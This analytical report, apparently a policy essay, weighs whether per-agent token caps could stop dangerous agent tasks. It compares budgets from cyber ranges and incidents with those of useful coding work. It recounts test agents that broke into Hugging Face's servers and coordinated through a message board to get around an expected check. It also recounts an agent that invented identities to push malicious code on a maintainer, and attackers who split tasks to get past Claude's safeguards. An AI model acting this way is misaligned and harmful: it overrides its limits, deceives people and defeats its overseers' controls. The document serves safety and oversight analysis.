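| Event | Time (UTC) | Hours since the first runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first of these agents start | 7 July, about 21:00 | 0 |
| An agent reaches the public internet | 8 July, 00:06 | 3 |
| An agent opens the main message board | 8 July, about 23:00 | 26 |
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 61 |
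| A Hugging Face server gives away internal files | 11 July, 04:38 | 80 |
| An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 91 |
| Agents have administrator access to several groups of servers | 12 July, by about 05:00 | 104 |
| Last action that Hugging Face recovered | 13 July, 14:14 | 137 |

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face or helped them do it. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test.

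Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed.

The count of 17,600 actions is weak evidence of the agents' budgets because it leaves out most of what they did inside OpenAI's systems, including days of planning and failed schemes. Hugging Face could count only the actions it could reconstruct, mainly from logs on an outside server that the agents had taken over as a base. Those actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, fewer than the 59 model calls in an average Copilot session.

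### How much computing the attack used

OpenAI gave the agents a range of budgets to measure the most they could do. Some agents had far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's products allow, and many ran for several days. OpenAI had the exact figures removed from the investigators' report, but Wijk and colleagues say the transcripts were often many millions of tokens long.

A transcript contains each piece of text once, while an agent's token use also counts every time the agent rereads that text. In the earlier example of an agent that summarises old turns, 600 turns add 1.2 million tokens of text but use about 40 million. At that ratio, an agent with a transcript of 5 million tokens would have used about 170 million, and 700 such agents would have used nearly 120 billion, about one and a half times as many as the Bun rewrite. At the average price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on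 Zero Energy, those tokens would cost about $270,000.

This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The 5 million is a guess at what "many millions" means, and OpenAI's scaffold may handle long conversations differently. The total also includes everything the agents did before they joined the attack, so the attack itself probably used much less.

Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 in model credits analysing the incident over six days, mostly on agents that read the transcripts. The investigation cost more than any of the useful projects described earlier and may have cost more than the attack itself, so a cap on total spending low enough to stop the attack could also have stopped the investigation.

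### What a cap on each agent would have changed

The agents took over outside servers, but their models kept running on OpenAI's machines, so they were still subject to any limit OpenAI set, unlike a copy running on stolen hardware. A low enough limit would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. If it had stopped every agent after six hours, the first agents would have stopped about 20 hours before the main board opened.

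But a six-hour limit would also have missed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to take over Zero Energy, since the model later needed a median of 15.4 hours to do it. OpenAI could have accepted a less informative test, or given long budgets to only a few closely watched agents.

A moderate cap would have done less, because agents could continue one another's work through the message board. About 19 hours after finding the Hugging Face credentials, the same agent found the way to make a server return internal files. A 12-hour cap would have stopped it between the two discoveries, but it had already posted the credentials where hundreds of other agents could use them. The agent that opened the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, which then assigned work to many others.

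The agents on the message board could build on saved work, like those in the Bun rewrite. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so the group often recruited agents with little budget left. A lower budget cap would have shortened every run, but it would also have given the group more of these agents to recruit.

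An accident on 12 July gives some idea of the effect of stopping many agents at once. Around 01:30, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped together, and by early that morning all eleven main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think something external ended the runs, since they didn't see agents discussing a time when many budgets would run out. The number of actions that Hugging Face recovered fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The remaining agents still downloaded a large private file and changed a private code repository before Hugging Face locked them out. Activity may also have declined because the attack had revealed little about how the test was scored.

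On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code from the earlier activity in the package service's storage. They used these to regain administrator access to the service without repeating the work it first took to get it.

### Attacks directed by people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Some security researchers questioned how independent the AI had been, partly because Anthropic published few technical details that others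 could check.

The attackers broke each operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told Claude that it was working for a security company on defensive tests. They did both to get past the model's safeguards, but splitting the work would also help them stay below a cap on each task. If people step in five times during an operation, they divide it into six stretches of agent work, and each could be a separate run with its own budget. The people can pass what one run found to the next, as the message board did for OpenAI's agents.

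Anthropic didn't publish the campaign's token use or cost, but it said that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. If the whole campaign took 10,000 requests, a number invented for this example, and each was as large as the average model call in Copilot, it would have used 1.25 billion tokens. That is about 42 million per target, a little more than the smallest budget that was enough for The Last Ones. The real number of requests could be much larger.

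The 80% to 90% figure also measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult or valuable that work was. People chose the targets and decided when to go further, which can save an agent a lot of searching. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes made up credentials or presented public information as secret. A token count would include the agent's wasted effort but not the hours people spent directing it, so it would understate the resources the attack required and overstate what AI could do alone with the same budget.

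A single theft can take much less time. Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes a real attacker who used an AI agent to break into a system through a known type of weakness, move through the network and copy an internal database within an hour. That is about as long as the slower replications in Palisade's experiment, and only a little longer than the longest 0.1% of the stretches of work that Anthropic timed in Claude Code. Under the earlier assumptions, one agent taking one turn per minute for an hour would use about 3.7 million tokens. Several agents in parallel could use many times more.

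### AISI's own testing incident

Two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, agents in one of AISI's cyber range tests also started acting against outsiders. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The test consisted of 122 runs of seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions in all that went beyond the test and were directed at real people and organisations.

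Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It also left public messages and instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led agents to believe that the task couldn't be solved within its intended limits, but other agents went beyond those limits even though they had everything they needed.

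AISI's summary of the incident gives dates but no token counts. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's two Astra models each cost $10 to $11 per hour and used roughly 3 to 5 million tokens per hour. An agent that worked continuously for three days at those rates would use about 220 to 340 million tokens and cost about $750. The incident's totals may differ because Mythos 5 has different prices and may work at a different speed, and because an agent uses few tokens while it waits for a person to reply.

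The attack failed, so even an exact figure would not show how large a budget a successful one needs. The maintainer might have refused however many tokens the agent used, or a slightly better first message might have worked within the first hour. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert.

### Harmful acts that take almost no computing

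Some harmful acts need only a few steps. For example, an agent could send a false tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The police might waste time on it, and an innocent person could come under suspicion.

Filling in a web form might take an agent ten turns. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the agent rereads the earlier text every time, it uses about 110,000 tokens, a small fraction of an average Copilot session. No practical cap could prevent an agent from sending a false tip this way, because any useful work on the web would require a budget large enough to send one.

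The small budget needed to send a false tip doesn't mean that sustained operations need only a small budget too. A tip is complete once the agent has sent it, while taking over a network requires a series of steps that each depend on the last, often with a lot of searching and many failures in between. The budget for one step doesn't show how many steps there are or how often an agent has to repeat them. The tip also gives nobody any lasting power or access, so sending it is not a threat-relevant task. Using it in the numerator of the budget ratio would make the ratio tiny, and an operator would learn nothing from it about self-replication or intrusions.

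A small act can still be part of a larger operation. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials online and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the break-in, but finding exposed credentials was an important step in that attack too.

An agent can also do more damage with very little extra computing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent requested only a simulation whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems. Carrying out those commands would have taken almost no additional tokens. Most of the budget had gone on getting access, and a budget cap could do little to limit the damage once an agent had that access.

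### What incidents can show about budgets

The estimates for individual agents fall within the range of useful work, although they are far less certain than the measurements from cyber ranges.

| Work | Duration | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Database theft described by Clark | Under an hour | About 4 million (assumes a turn a minute) |
| Average Copilot session | – | 7.3 million |
| Agent in the Hugging Face attack | Often several days | About 170 million (assumes a 5-million-token transcript) |
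| Main agent in AISI's incident, which failed | Up to about three days | 220 to 340 million (assumes Zero Energy rates) |
| One MirrorCode program | – | Up to 1 billion |

If these estimates are roughly right, a cap of 100 million tokens per agent would have interrupted many of the agents at Hugging Face. But a much smaller budget might have been enough, because OpenAI's agents spent much of theirs unnecessarily. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would check how they had found it. Most of what they did next, including the break-in, was an attempt to get around the check they expected.

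An attacker whose goal was to break into Hugging Face could have skipped most of this. The agents took less than 44 hours to go from finding the credentials to having administrator access, and many of them duplicated one another's work. But OpenAI had trained the research model while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. That may have made the model better at finding both again, so another model might have needed more tokens.

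Known incidents are also not a random sample. An operation that runs for days and makes thousands of failed attempts is more likely to be noticed than one that takes an hour, so the known cases may overstate how long intrusions by agents usually last. Attackers who succeed without being detected don't publish their costs, and the companies that do are mostly AI developers and testers, whose agents had unusually large budgets and weaker safeguards than public models.

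None of these incidents shows how many tokens an agent would need to keep access for a long time. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and the agents in AISI's incident never got their code accepted. To stay in a network for months, an intruder has to avoid notice and regain access whenever someone cuts it off. That could take far more tokens than the break-in, or very few if the intruder mostly waits.

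## Whether detection and defence make dangerous tasks longer

Most of the budgets measured so far come from attacks that nobody resisted. The cyber ranges had no defenders, and nobody tried to remove the copies that Palisade's agents made. Real targets have administrators, fraud teams and police. If these defenders make dangerous tasks much longer, the budget ratio could be far higher than the tests suggest. But resistance can also make an attempt fail without making it longer, and a budget cap stops only attempts that run long.

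### What an opponent adds

When a defender changes passwords, disconnects machines or freezes accounts, an intruder may have to repeat work. A bug, by contrast, stays where it is while an agent looks for it.

Mistakes are also harder to undo. An agent can recover from a failed test in a coding task with a few more turns, but an alarm can end an intrusion. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) applies this to an agent trying to spread through a company's computers and avoid shutdown for weeks. The agent has to get a long chain of steps right without one catastrophic mistake. It also has to take many actions to achieve anything significant, so David Rein of METR expected the company to catch it within days, or weeks at most.

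Agents do best when they can make many small attempts and see at once whether each has worked. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled in environments without clear feedback, and in 2026 METR still found them much weaker where trial and error was difficult or risky. An intruder gets little feedback on whether defenders have noticed it, because they may stay quiet while they investigate.

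Finally, some operations have to keep running for a long time. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that ends the operation, it has a 74% chance of lasting a month but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate themselves successfully in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to get new computing power and keep access to it, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

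All of this makes dangerous tasks harder, but only some of it uses more tokens. An agent uses more tokens when it repeats lost work or checks each step more carefully. It uses hardly any while waiting, and none after a fatal mistake.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run used 73 million tokens, while the largest MirrorCode program used up to 1 billion. If token use grows as task length to a power between 1 and 1.5, resistance would have to make the takeover 6 to 14 times as long before it needed more tokens than the MirrorCode job. An increase that large is plausible for an intruder who has to stay for months, but much less so for one who leaves after copying a database.

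Resistance can even give attackers a reason to choose shorter attacks. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimates that attackers using AI can go from first access to stealing data in as little as 25 minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Suppose defenders have the same chance of noticing an intruder in every hour, and take 10 hours on average to notice one. A 25-minute theft would escape notice 96% of the time, but a 15.4-hour takeover like the median one on Zero Energy would do so only 21% of the time. The budget ratio depends on the dangerous task that needs the smallest budget, which may be the one that resistance lengthens least.

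### METR's 20-hour judgement

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used time horizons to judge whether OpenAI's models might soon be capable of rogue replication, meaning that they could evade shutdown and could acquire and maintain the resources they need to run without humans. The model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes.

METR extrapolated past growth six months ahead, took a value near the top of the resulting range and arrived at 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, and judged that even 20 hours was too short for rogue replication.

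One reason was reliability. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled engineer 20 hours, such as setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails. METR expected such a model to succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a quarter as long, or 5 hours. An agent hiding from the police and fraud teams would need to be much more reliable than that, at much more complex operations. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

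These are good reasons to think that replication needs more than a 20-hour horizon, but they don't show how much more. The inference from horizon to risk relied on METR's experience with earlier agents, and the forecast depended on there being no sudden break in the trend.

The evaluation also suggests that budget was not the main obstacle at the time. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, more than it had ever used, but tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference. If a model can't do a task reliably at any practical budget, capping the budget adds little protection.

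Time horizons have since reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. That is above the 13 hours and 25 minutes projected for April, although the projection was for OpenAI's models and used an older task collection. The interval around the estimate runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder, so the tasks can't reliably show when a model passes 20 hours.

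METR's more recent assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), relies less on a single number of hours. It concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small hidden operations but could not make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months and planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is a personal impression, not a measurement, but it suggests that the judgement of November 2025 is a poor guide to the newest models.

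### How reliability falls with length

METR's argument depends on how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer:

p = 2^(−T/h)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, T is the time a human would need and h is the agent's 50% horizon. The agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of human work, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A task with many steps would behave like this if failing any one step ruined the task and the agent rarely recovered from mistakes.

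Under the model, an agent is highly reliable only on very short tasks. If its 50% horizon is h, its 99% horizon is h · log₂(1/0.99), or about h/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. It would complete a 160-hour operation, about a month of human work, only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates are lower.

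| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by the half-life model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 52 minutes | About 30 minutes |

The gap may not be real. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 80% horizon runs from 9 to 80 minutes, which includes the prediction. Errors in the human times also distort both horizons. METR (2026) estimated, very tentatively, that correcting for such errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that would give a 50% horizon of 113 minutes and an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, a ratio of 0.32, as the half-life model predicts.

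Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, which can be written as:

p = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure appears to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that this persuaded him to give up the assumption of a constant risk of failure.

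The value of k matters a great deal for both very reliable work and very long operations. The table applies the two curves to an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| | Half-life model (k = 1) | Hamilton's curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Success on a 160-hour operation | 0.1% | 6% |

With k = 0.6, the agent is less dependable on short tasks but about 60 times as likely to complete the long operation. An attacker who can retry would need about 16 attempts on average instead of 1,024.

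Neither column is reliable at the extremes. METR's logistic curve and Hamilton's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that Hamilton's predicts a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A falling curve also doesn't show that the risk falls within any single task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that tasks with constant risk can produce the same curve if some are harder than others. The agent's few successes on long tasks then come mostly from the easier ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than the rate for any one task.

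Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Zhao compared how often an agent succeeds once at a task with how often it succeeds twice. For the five best models in METR's older data, the results were evidence against a falling risk and suggested a rising one. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

Other tests are mixed too. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, Qwen3 30B succeeded at 22% of long tasks, when a constant risk would have predicted 33% from its results on short ones. The paper presents this as evidence that reliability falls faster than a constant risk implies. However, the ten models averaged 76% on short tasks and 51% on long ones, where the same calculation would predict only about 34%, so their average reliability fell more slowly than a constant risk implies. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that risk accelerates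 over a run, and recommends planning for less reliability than a constant risk would give.

### The argument from cost

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, a forum essay, turned the half-life model into an argument about money. If an agent has to start a task again after every failure, the expected cost of one success is:

cost = c · T · 2^(T/h)

Here c is the agent's cost per hour of human work. Human labour costs the same for every hour, but the agent's cost of completing a task grows exponentially with the task's length, so beyond some length a human is always cheaper. Stakenborg assumed a 5-hour horizon, $17.60 per hour for the agent and $150 per hour for a human, and added some costs for human oversight and long conversations. Under these assumptions, an eight-hour task costs $597 with an agent and $1,200 with a human, while a 40-hour task costs $243,000 with an agent and $6,000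 with a human.

After Ord mentioned Hamilton's results, Stakenborg wrote an updated version with k = 0.7. In that version, the 40-hour task costs about $14,000, or $37,000 if a human spends a fifth of the task's length checking each attempt. Stakenborg still concluded that the most dangerous agents, those that can carry out month-long plans on their own, would become viable late. Agents would not reach a 50% chance of success on such plans until January 2029 if the trend in the essay holds.

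That date depends on a trend that already looks too slow. Stakenborg started from 5 hours in February 2026 and assumed a doubling every seven months, which gives 16 hours in early 2027. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR also estimated that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If they kept doubling at that rate from 16 hours in March 2026, they would reach 160 hours in May 2027, about 20 months before Stakenborg's date. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025.

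Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Agents' progress on messy, dangerous operations could lag behind benchmarks in the same way.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the agent starts over after every failure. With a 5-hour horizon and a constant risk of failure, a 40-hour task takes 256 attempts on average and costs about $180,000 before oversight. If the task is divided into eight 5-hour parts and the result of each is saved, each part takes two attempts on average and the whole task costs about $1,400.

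Stakenborg recognised that splitting a plan helps but warned that it adds coordination work, loses context and doesn't suit every plan. In the updated version, Stakenborg argued that sharing a plan among several agents makes success less likely because every agent has to succeed. That is true if each agent gets only one try, but splitting needs a much smaller budget if agents can repeat a failed part, as those on OpenAI's message board could.

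Defenders can make the task longer here by removing an intruder's access after each failure. This destroys the intruder's saved progress and moves the cost from $1,400 back towards $180,000. If defenders notice nothing, the intruder can still use the cheaper approach.

The comparison with human wages matters less for attacks. A company won't pay an agent $14,000 for work that a person would do for $6,000, but a criminal might if the attack earns more than $14,000 and no person with the necessary skill is willing to do it. An attacker can also skip much of the human checking, since trying a stolen password shows whether it works. Stakenborg excluded deliberate misuse from the updated essay, so its late dates are better evidence about agents that have to fund themselves than about agents with a human backer.

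### Retries and the chance of being caught

An attacker doesn't need 99% reliability if a failed attempt costs little. When attempts are independent, the expected cost per success, which METR lists as cost-of-pass, is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If each attempt costs $168, the median on Zero Energy, and has a 30% chance of success, a success would cost $560 on average.

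Now suppose that defenders catch each failed attempt with probability d and that being caught ends the campaign. Let P be the chance of eventual success. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails without being caught and is back where it started:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for P gives:

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.3, the results are:

| Chance that defenders catch a failure | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
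|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 46% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 30% | 1.0 |

Better detection cuts the attacker's chance of success by half or more. It also ends the campaign sooner, after fewer attempts, so the campaign uses fewer tokens. Better detection therefore doesn't make a budget cap more effective.

An attacker who is caught may be able to start again elsewhere, after replacing accounts, servers and stolen passwords. If this costs L each time, the expected cost of a success becomes:

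cost = (cost per attempt + (1 − p) · d · L) / p

If L is $5,000, a number invented for this example, a success costs about $1,100 when defenders catch 5% of failures and $6,400 when they catch half. In both cases, $560 of that is spent on the model. At the higher rate, detection makes the attack more than ten times as expensive, but almost all of the increase would fall outside a cap on tokens.

Retries help much less when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of eventual success is 17% if defenders catch 5% of failures and 2% if they catch half. An attacker running a month-long operation with many steps would therefore need either a much better model or defenders who rarely catch failures.

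Real attempts are also not fully independent. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retrying against one target may therefore achieve nothing, while trying different targets gives the attacker new chances. A failed attempt can also reveal something useful to the attacker or prompt the defenders to fix the weakness.

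### Which dangerous tasks allow retries

Searching for flaws in software that anyone can download is the easiest case for an attacker, because the agent can work on its own copy, where the chance of being caught is close to zero, and contact a real target only once the attack works. The opposition argument doesn't apply to that search, which may use more of the budget than any other part of the attack.

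An attacker can also retry when stealing from many weakly protected companies, because one company that catches an intruder may not warn the others in time. An agent that copies itself onto poorly defended machines can retry too. If it tries 100 suitable servers and succeeds on 10% of them, it makes about 10 copies. The failures might eventually lead investigators to the attacker, but they don't automatically stop copies already running elsewhere.

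Retrying is much harder for an agent that needs one particular target, because a company that finds an intruder in its systems can change every password and look for other footholds. Retrying is harder still for an agent hiding inside its own developer, since the developer can investigate every copy of the model once it catches one. Long-term survival is also difficult, because a single discovery can shut down all of an agent's copies if they share a payment account or a way of communicating. Independent copies would be more robust, but they couldn't coordinate as easily.

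METR's emphasis on reliability is convincing for these operations, because the agent has to avoid serious mistakes for weeks and may need many extra tokens to check its work and rebuild what it loses. These operations probably need the largest budgets of any dangerous tasks. A budget cap that stopped them would still allow the quick thefts and the copying.

### Whether useful work also needs reliability

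The need for reliability would raise the budget ratio only if it affected dangerous tasks more than useful ones. Ord considers 99% reliability necessary for much useful work. METR similarly says that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. For example, a company would not let an agent run its payroll if one payment in five went to the wrong person.

Customers can often get reliability by paying for retries. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the customer can recognise a correct result, three independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, though the customer has to budget for all three. Software tests can identify correct results for a lot of programming, and in much the same way, a working password shows an attacker that a break-in attempt has succeeded.

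Extra attempts don't help when the customer has no easy way to check which one succeeded. This is a problem both for legal advice and for staying hidden in a network. A customer can pay a lawyer to review legal advice before anyone acts on it, but a hidden agent has nobody to ask whether the defenders have noticed it. This puts staying hidden at a disadvantage compared with useful work, mostly by making failure more likely, and a budget cap doesn't add to that risk.

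## What a budget cap would block and what it would let through

The table lists budgets for copying a model, stealing a database and taking over a network alongside those for useful work, in order of tokens used. Some of the budgets for the dangerous tasks are very rough, and a dash marks a missing figure. The tests and incidents described so far include no budgets for the dangerous tasks that probably need the largest ones, such as staying hidden in a company's network for months.

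| Task | Kind | Tokens | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Copilot turn | Useful | 1 million | $0.35 to $2.10 | – |
| Copying a model to a weakly protected machine | Dangerous | About 4 million (rough estimate) | $0.50 to $8 in hardware | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Stealing a company's database | Dangerous | About 4 million (rough estimate) | – | Under an hour |
| Average Copilot session | Useful | 7.3 million | $2.50 to $15 | – |
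| Average commit in the Bun rewrite | Useful | 12 million | $25 | – |
| Average TraceLab session | Useful | 13 million | – | – |
| Zero Energy, fastest run | Dangerous | About 22 million (estimate) | $50 | 5.3 hours |
| The Last Ones, smallest budget that was enough | Dangerous | 30 million | – | – |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | Dangerous | 73 million | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run | Dangerous | About 130 million (estimate) | $429 | 42.6 hours |
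| One agent in the Hugging Face attack | Dangerous | About 170 million (rough estimate) | – | Often several days |
| One MirrorCode program | Useful | Up to 1 billion | $350 to $2,100 | – |
| Whole Bun rewrite | Useful | 79 billion | $165,000 | 11 days |
| All agents in the Hugging Face attack | Dangerous | About 120 billion (rough estimate) | $270,000 | 5.7 days |
| GitHub's Copilot rewrite | Useful | – | $120,000 | 14.5 weeks |
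| Staying hidden in a network for months | Dangerous | – | – | – |
| Replicating and paying for itself for months | Dangerous | – | – | – |

A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.1 million turns in the Copilot study, which works out to about a million tokens each. TraceLab is a public record of 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers. Based on the totals in *TokTier* (2026), TraceLab sessions are nearly twice as large as Copilot's, possibly because developers who share their logs use agents more heavily than most.

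Every dangerous task in the table needs a larger budget than the average turn, but nearly all of them need less than large projects do. No single cap can therefore allow all the useful work and stop all the dangerous tasks.

### What five caps would stop

The next table assumes that the cap applies to one agent's run, that a whole session counts as one run, and that no later run continues the work.

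| Cap | Useful work it stops | Dangerous tasks it stops | Dangerous tasks it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Average Copilot session and anything larger | All of them, if the rough estimates are right | Short hacking exercises |
| 10 million | Average Bun commit, average TraceLab session, MirrorCode program | Every network takeover | Copying, database theft |
| 50 million | MirrorCode program | Median Zero Energy runs, many Hugging Face agents | Also the fastest Zero Energy run and some runs of The Last Ones |
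| 100 million | MirrorCode program | At least half of GPT-6 Astra's Zero Energy runs, many Hugging Face agents | Also GPT-6.2 Astra's median run |
| 1 billion | None of the single runs | None of the single runs | All of them |

The lowest cap would block a lot of useful work and still leave agents with some hacking ability. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one of AISI's hacking suites within 2.5 million tokens. Each of those tasks tests a narrow skill, so a person directing an attack could still get help with single steps.

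A cap of 10 million tokens would block less useful work. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their answers were right, 13% of runs on TerminalBench used up 10 million tokens without a correct answer. Some of those runs would have failed with any budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of runs used up their budget of 30 million tokens.

An operator who worries mainly about break-ins would do best with a cap of about 20 million tokens, just below the fastest takeover of Zero Energy. But that figure depends on a single run on a network where no person or AI was responding to the attack, and a better model could need fewer tokens. Caps of 50 million and 100 million tokens let some takeovers through and still block the longest useful runs.

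### The budget ratio for sessions and projects

Calculating the budget ratio requires a budget that covers a stated share of useful work. The Copilot data include an average but no percentiles, so it is unclear what share of sessions a budget set at that average would cover.

A lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities with a few very large values, shows how much this could matter. If sessions average 7.3 million tokens and the natural logarithm of a session's tokens has a standard deviation of 1, 99% of sessions need less than 45 million. With a standard deviation of 1.5, 99% need less than 78 million. Both standard deviations are guesses, and the table uses the larger one for its second column of ratios.

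| Dangerous task | Average session (7.3 million) | 99% of sessions (78 million, assumed spread) | One MirrorCode program (1 billion) | Whole Bun rewrite (79 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.00005 |
| Zero Energy, fastest run | 3 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| The Last Ones, smallest budget | 4 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
| Zero Energy, median run | 10 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.0009 |

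Strictly, only the first row counts, because the ratio uses the dangerous task that needs the smallest budget. In that row, the ratio is below one even for average sessions. An operator who can rule out copying without a budget cap, for example by keeping agents off outside networks, could use the second row instead, where the ratio is 3 for an average session and 0.02 for a MirrorCode program.

The choice of useful work therefore affects the answer more than the choice of dangerous task. Using the MirrorCode program instead of the average session divides every ratio by about 140, while the dangerous tasks in the table differ by a factor of only 20. Even setting the cap to allow 99% of sessions, rather than just the average one, could turn a favourable ratio into an unfavourable one.

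A company that sells short coding sessions could probably accept a cap of 20 million tokens, but one whose best customers leave agents to rebuild whole programs could not, even if it has few such customers.

### What the cap counts

The same number of tokens can be a loose cap or a very tight one, depending on whether it applies to a turn, a session, an account or everything an organisation's agents use. The average Copilot session has about seven turns. A cap of 2.5 million tokens per turn would be well above what the average turn uses, but the same cap per session would stop the average session about a third of the way through.

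A per-turn cap that suits ordinary Copilot use would interrupt useful work by GitHub's cloud agents far more often. These agents work alone after a developer assigns them a task, and Richards and colleagues found that they made an average of 45.6 tool calls per response to a request. A turn in the Copilot study has only about eight model calls. Liu and colleagues found that agents make roughly one tool call per model call, which suggests about eight tool calls per Copilot turn.

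A cap per account would have much less room than a cap per session. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about ten times as many tokens as an average session, but only about two and a half times the average total per user in the Copilot sample, which was about 30 million tokens across 3.2 million users. The users' real monthly totals were probably higher, because the data are only a sample from one month. An account cap also has to leave room for the heaviest legitimate users, and it limits a customer's total only if each customer has one account.

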